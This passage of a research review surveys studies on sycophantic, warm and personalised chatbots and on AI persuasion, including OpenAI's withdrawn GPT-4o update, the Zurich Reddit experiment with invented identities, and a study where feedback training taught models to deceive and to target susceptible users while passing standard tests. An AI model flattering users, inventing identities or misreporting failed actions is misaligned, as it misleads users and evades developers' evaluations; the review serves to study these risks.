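Their result shows that training on chats can do as much harm without added warmth. But warmth may still have caused harm in the earlier experiment, where cold training on a tenth as many conversations did little damage. Shi and colleagues also scored general knowledge by exact match, so a model could score lower just because it phrased its answers differently, even if it knew as much as before.

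In a further experiment, the researchers trained the models on examples closer to the test questions. One set of examples was warm throughout, while the other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for users with mistaken views and warm ones for emotional support. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the uniformly warm models lost between 9 and 23 points. With matched tones, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20. The matched examples also taught the models to disagree, so tone may not explain the whole difference. On a separate test, even the models trained on matched tones gave the sycophantic answer at least 90% of the time.

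Warmth does have benefits. Warm training on the chats raised two of the three models' scores for counselling replies, as judged by GPT-4o, by 0.8 and 0.9 points, and barely changed the third's. The loss of accuracy also seems avoidable in some cases. When Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to always be warm, its general knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%, but it did better when the prompt asked for warmth only in response to emotional content.

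### Advice that takes the user's side

These experiments measured how reliable warm models are, not how much people trust them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured trust directly in people who received advice about personal conflicts.

They first compared 11 models with people. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions about 48% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. This second result is weak evidence of bias, because random guessing between the two possible verdicts would have given about 50%. A test of bias would also need posts where the community had sided with the user.

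The experiments on people give stronger evidence. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. GPT-4o had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the supportive model, on scales of seven or eight points.

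| Rating | First imagined-conflict experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| The model is capable and reliable | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| The model is moral and has integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| I would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After supportive advice, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% after critical advice.

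Agreement raised trust, but undeservedly, at least in the live chats, because GPT-4o's verdict was fixed before the participant typed anything, whichever side it took. Participants still described the supportive model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

It is less clear whether the supportive model made people's judgement worse. The researchers had no independent verdict on the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral adviser, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference could therefore come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves.

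A friendly tone mattered much less than agreement. In the first imagined-conflict experiment, half the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral. The style had no significant effect on how people judged the conflict, how they rated the reply's quality or whether they would return. A warm model may therefore gain trust mainly by agreeing more, although one written reply is a weak test of warmth's effect over months of use.

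Trust was also a poor guide to influence. When Cheng and colleagues told participants that the same reply came from a person and not an AI, they trusted it more, but it affected their view of the conflict about equally. Labelling advice as AI-generated may make people sceptical without protecting them from it. (Research on persuasion asks a related question, whether a model's arguments can change people's opinions.)

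### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A preference for agreement becomes a larger problem when developers train models on users' ratings. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

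The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. Users also usually rate a reply before finding out whether its advice works.

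The same preference affected the pre-release checks. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

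### Models fitted to individual users

Personalisation could help by giving people what they individually need, or it could make a model better at pleasing them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested it on 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier for PRISM, the collection that Neplenbroek and colleagues also used. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

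- a standard Llama 3.1 8B;
- the same model trained further on everyone's earlier ratings;
- a model trained on those ratings that also learned a short code for each person, made up of ten token-sized lists of numbers;
- a Llama model whose prompt described the person, using either demographics alone or a fuller profile.

When participants saw one reply from each model, they chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the individually trained model 5.8 points higher than the standard one on a 100-point scale, and the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher. About three quarters of the improvement therefore required no information about the individual.

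Participants also judged which replies seemed personalised to them, and the models ranked in the same order. A model given no information about them seemed more personalised than one whose prompt described them. Feeling understood is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has used any information about the user.

Length explains part of these preferences. The prompted model wrote the shortest first replies, and the odds that a participant would choose a reply rose 57% with each additional 100 characters. The individually trained model still had a significant advantage after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. They caution that prompting probably works better with leading models than with the small ones they used.

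To see what else people liked, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The last column of the table is the product of the first two, a rough estimate of each trait's contribution.

| Trait | Increase after training on ratings | Rating points per unit of the trait | Estimated gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
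| Seeking a relationship with the user | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

These are correlations, but they suggest that people liked concrete, tailored content more than flattery. Such content is a better reason to trust a model if it is correct, but the specificity score didn't measure correctness. Fitting explanations to the reader also gives them a better basis for trust, because someone who can follow an explanation is more likely to notice a mistake in it. The students in Park and colleagues' study preferred replies written for their level.

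But training on ratings also increased sycophancy and relationship-seeking, much as OpenAI described. The experiment lasted less than an hour on average, so it can't show whether people who came to rely on such a model would be better or worse off.

### Where simulated users gave the wrong picture

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users because real ones are expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and stated preferences. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants did. When GPT-4o instead read the real conversations and ranked the models, it reversed the participants' top two.

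The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals. Simulated users picked their real counterpart's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o picked it 40% of the time when it read that person's own conversations. People's ratings and rankings of the same conversations identified the same favourite 69% of the time.

Simulated users ranked the model listed first as the best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%, whereas people only slightly preferred the model listed last. The simulated users talked about safe policy topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while only people raised abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Simulated users were also far more flattering and agreeable than people.

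Because of this last difference, a developer who tests only with simulated users could miss sycophancy building up. In real conversations, people and models reinforced each other's sycophancy, and a more sycophantic message from one tended to precede a more sycophantic reply from the other. With simulated users, the model tended to become less sycophantic after a more sycophantic user message. Kirk and colleagues used a simple simulation method, and newer ones may do better.

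### What users think a chatbot can infer

Participants in *PRISM-X* preferred personalisation they could control. Methods based on their own statements and ratings scored 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that make inferences from sources such as chat history or demographics. TalkTuner's participants could see and correct such inferences, which helped some trust the chatbot. Most users have no such display, so they must guess what their messages reveal.

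Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people recognise what a language model can infer from a comment. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and email addresses.) They showed 240 American adults short invented comments, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, including age, occupation and income. Participants recognised the attribute 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. They also often thought a comment revealed things that it didn't.

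The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to reword it so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. One comment said people had respected the writer "driving them around" more after the writer turned 30, which suggested that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model could still infer the occupation. Another participant hid a master's degree in business by replacing "MBA" with "my degree".

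Simple paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least effective. In a sample of 124 rewrites, it worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general. These rates are useful only for comparing the approaches, because Wang and colleagues chose similar numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites. People might also try harder to hide their own secrets than to hide details in a stranger's comment.

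ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the comments when the researchers gave it the same task. But anyone who asks a chatbot to hide a personal detail has to show it the original message first.

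## Persuasion fitted to the individual

A chatbot that can work out someone's age or politics from their messages might use that information to change their mind. Political campaigns and advertisers already try to fit messages to individuals or groups, a practice called microtargeting, and language models make it easy to write a different argument for every reader. This raises the separate questions of whether tailoring works better than giving everyone the same good argument and whether it is manipulative.

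### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is open about its goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to think them over. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

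On this definition, fitting an argument to someone isn't manipulative in itself. A chatbot arguing for a lower speed limit could give a parent figures on accidents near schools and a cyclist figures on accidents at junctions. Both people can weigh the figures if they are true and relevant. Inventing figures would be manipulative even if the chatbot gave everyone the same ones.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. By that standard, a shopping assistant that secretly favours a sponsor's cameras is manipulative even if everything it says about them is true.

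Akbulut and colleagues also separate the process of manipulation from its outcome. Manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, and a change of mind doesn't show that manipulation took place. Most persuasion experiments measure only the change of mind, so their results alone aren't evidence of manipulation.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. The debates lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion.

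Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, taken from a survey. The prompt told GPT-4 to use these details to choose more persuasive arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares participants' odds of ending up closer to the opponent's side with the odds after debating a human opponent who had no such details.

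| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81.2% increase multiplies the odds by 1.812. So when GPT-4 with personal details and an ordinary human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812).

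That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. The odds were 48.7% higher with the details, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The original paper reported a significant difference (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected in an *Author Correction* (2026).

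Each of the two GPT-4 groups had only 150 people. Judging by the width of the interval, personalisation would have had to raise the odds by about 53% to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It is inconclusive on whether personalisation helps, but it does show that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than ordinary human opponents.

These debates show little sign of manipulation. The opponent's aim was obvious, and GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge. Participants learned only afterwards whether their opponent was an AI, but about three in four of those who had debated GPT-4 had already guessed that it was.

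### A much larger experiment on politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. A model tried to persuade each participant of one of 707 political positions, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

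The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest put the person's initial rating, and their explanation of it, in the model's prompt. The other two also used nine facts about the person, such as age and party affiliation, either to train the model itself or to train a second model that chose among the first model's possible replies. The table compares the average effect of personalisation with the effects of other changes.

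| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

In the version accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues add that models without personalisation moved people by 8.5 points. Personalisation therefore increased the effect by about 5%, while the prompt to provide facts increased it by 27% compared with a prompt that only told the model to be persuasive. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the three studies.

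Models were more persuasive when prompts led them to make more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true. When prompted to provide facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

This makes the most effective strategy hard to classify. Giving people facts and evidence looks like rational persuasion, but people can't reason well from false claims. Akbulut and colleagues count a false claim as manipulation only if it is deliberate, and these models may have run out of accurate things to say. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use made-up information. That was deliberate deception, but it didn't make the model more persuasive than the ordinary prompt to provide facts.

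### How both results can hold

After the correction, the two studies barely conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small benefit from personalisation, and Salvi and colleagues' data are also consistent with a small one. If the true effect is the same in both settings, the larger study gives a far better estimate.

The effect could also really have been larger in Salvi and colleagues' debates, because they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A model that can make 25 claims has a good chance of including one that matters to the reader. If it has room for only one or two, it has to choose well, and knowing the reader's age or politics might help. Salvi and colleagues suspect that personalisation changed which issues GPT-4 raised, since its writing style hardly changed. Nobody seems to have tested whether personalisation matters more when messages are short.

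In both studies, even the models without personal details could read what the participant wrote. Someone who opposes a tax because of their small business will probably mention the business, and the model can respond to it. The 0.43 points therefore reflect only the benefit of having personal details in advance, not the whole benefit of adapting to a person. Participants in the debates often defended a view they didn't hold, so their messages may have revealed less about what would persuade them.

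Other studies are also divided. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, in seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that personalisation gives a persuader more options than a generic message does, and argues that researchers should ask which method works best and by how much.

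More options help only if the persuader chooses well. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), messages fitted to the reader raised more in donations than generic messages in only one of two studies. Messages fitted to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A chatbot that guesses wrongly about who it is talking to could therefore be less persuasive than one that doesn't guess.

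A chatbot's manner may also affect people's opinion of it more than their decisions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

### Newer models and longer conversations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, where conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, the AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

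The AI wrote 294 words per message and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Shortening the messages also removed other content, so this test alone can't show that the claims gave the AI its advantage, but the number of claims was also closely correlated with persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

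These experiments did not compare personalised arguments with generic ones, but they do show how persuasive a model can be when its prompt stresses information. The AI's advantage was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined, so supplying a lot of information seems to work on most kinds of people without being tailored to them.

Participants were poor at noticing false information. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). So a person may believe they have weighed the evidence when much of it was wrong.

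Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The study also can't show what repeated conversations would do, because fourteen minutes is short compared with months of using the same assistant.

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, they had Gemini 3 Pro argue for one option in conversations about public policy, finance or health. Some versions of the model had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others had a hidden goal but were told not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one option.

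The model could change beliefs and behaviour, and it used manipulative tactics when told to, but using them more often did not consistently make it more successful. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict influence by counting tactics in transcripts, or detect manipulation from a large change of opinion. The results also differed between subjects and countries.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

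On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies on the forum between November 2024 and March 2025.

For the personalised replies, one model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. Other models then wrote 16 drafts using these guesses, and a judge model picked the best. Generic replies went through the same process without the guesses. A third group of replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

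| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Written by ordinary users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Many of the replies used invented identities. According to the moderators' announcement, available in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Nobody in the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules forbid undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators only after several months of posting. They apologised for breaking the rules but said that the subject's importance justified this, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm.

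The moderators rejected this defence and filed an ethics complaint. They objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values, which the ethics commission had approved, to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter checks, but at first declined to oppose publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important.

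Outside researchers also criticised the experiment. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are arguing with other people, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, and the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers apologised again and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

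The results are very weak evidence about personalisation. If the three groups of AI replies were about equal in size, the gap between personalised and generic replies is roughly two deltas. The researchers also didn't report whether the guesses about the posters were right.

The comparison with people has other problems. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped more than half because they were later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would overstate the AI's success. The human figure is an average over everyone who replied, including people who made little effort, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy that the forum encourages, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new view a week later.

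The invented identities make the success rates even harder to interpret. Someone arguing about sexual violence may concede to a person who claims to have survived it, even if that person's argument is weak. The researchers don't report separate success rates for replies with and without such claims.

These identities are also the clearest manipulation in the persuasion experiments described here. They were deliberate lies that gave readers false reasons to believe the replies, and readers had no way to check them. The same would be true of a generic reply with an invented identity, so the manipulation lay more in the lies about the speaker than in the guesses about the reader.

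### Training that singles out susceptible users

The Zurich researchers set out to make their replies persuasive, but in a 2024 experiment, manipulation developed although nobody had asked for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get more thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, which were also language models.

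In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful wish, such as going back to drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the wish, and the rest rewarded good advice. Each user's background included clues about which group they were in, such as a description of them as dependent on the chatbot or able to make their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% did not approve of encouragement, so the model could please both groups only by treating them differently.

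The result also held when the backgrounds did not call these users gullible, so the model could use any detail that helped predict the rating, without needing to understand what makes a person gullible. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to act on signs of who the user is, but not that it forms a rich picture of them.

Average scores can miss this behaviour. Suppose the trained model gives harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who are susceptible and to nobody else. In a test with typical users, the average rate of harmful replies would be about 2%, which a developer might dismiss as occasional error. Separate scores would be 100% for susceptible users and 0% for everyone else. If the test questions contain no information about the user, as in many standard tests, the rate could be zero.

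Williams and colleagues found that, after training with users of whom 2% were susceptible, the therapy model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but backfired in another. A booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when it admitted an error. When trained on the filtered data, it stopped lying but tried to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

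Telling someone a failed booking went through is manipulation by any definition. The therapy chatbot's behaviour also counts as manipulation, since it left out the dangers of what it encouraged. It is less clear whether the manipulation was deliberate. The trained models sometimes wrote reasoning that justified deceiving users for their own good, but Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

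The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful advice, so the study can't show how often real training produces this result. The model was also small and is now old. But *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduced the same kind of targeting in a different training setup, and contrasted it with training in which the model has no information about the type of user. In theory, a model trained without that information fits its behaviour to an average over all users, so a minority's preference for validation could make it more indulgent with everyone, which would at least show up in an average score.

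*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also cites a study in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. The researchers in that study supplied the objective, whereas in Williams and colleagues' experiment the harmful behaviour came from the ratings.

### Agents with access to personal accounts

Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can use accounts that their users connect. This access could give a model far more information than the six survey answers in Salvi and colleagues' study, and it lets the model act for the user as well as advise them. But access is not evidence of manipulation, and none of these experiments tested either agent.

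A useful test would give the same agent matched requests from users who differ only in how easily they are swayed, and compare what it recommends, what it leaves out and who profits. An average satisfaction rating would not be enough, because the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were satisfied too.
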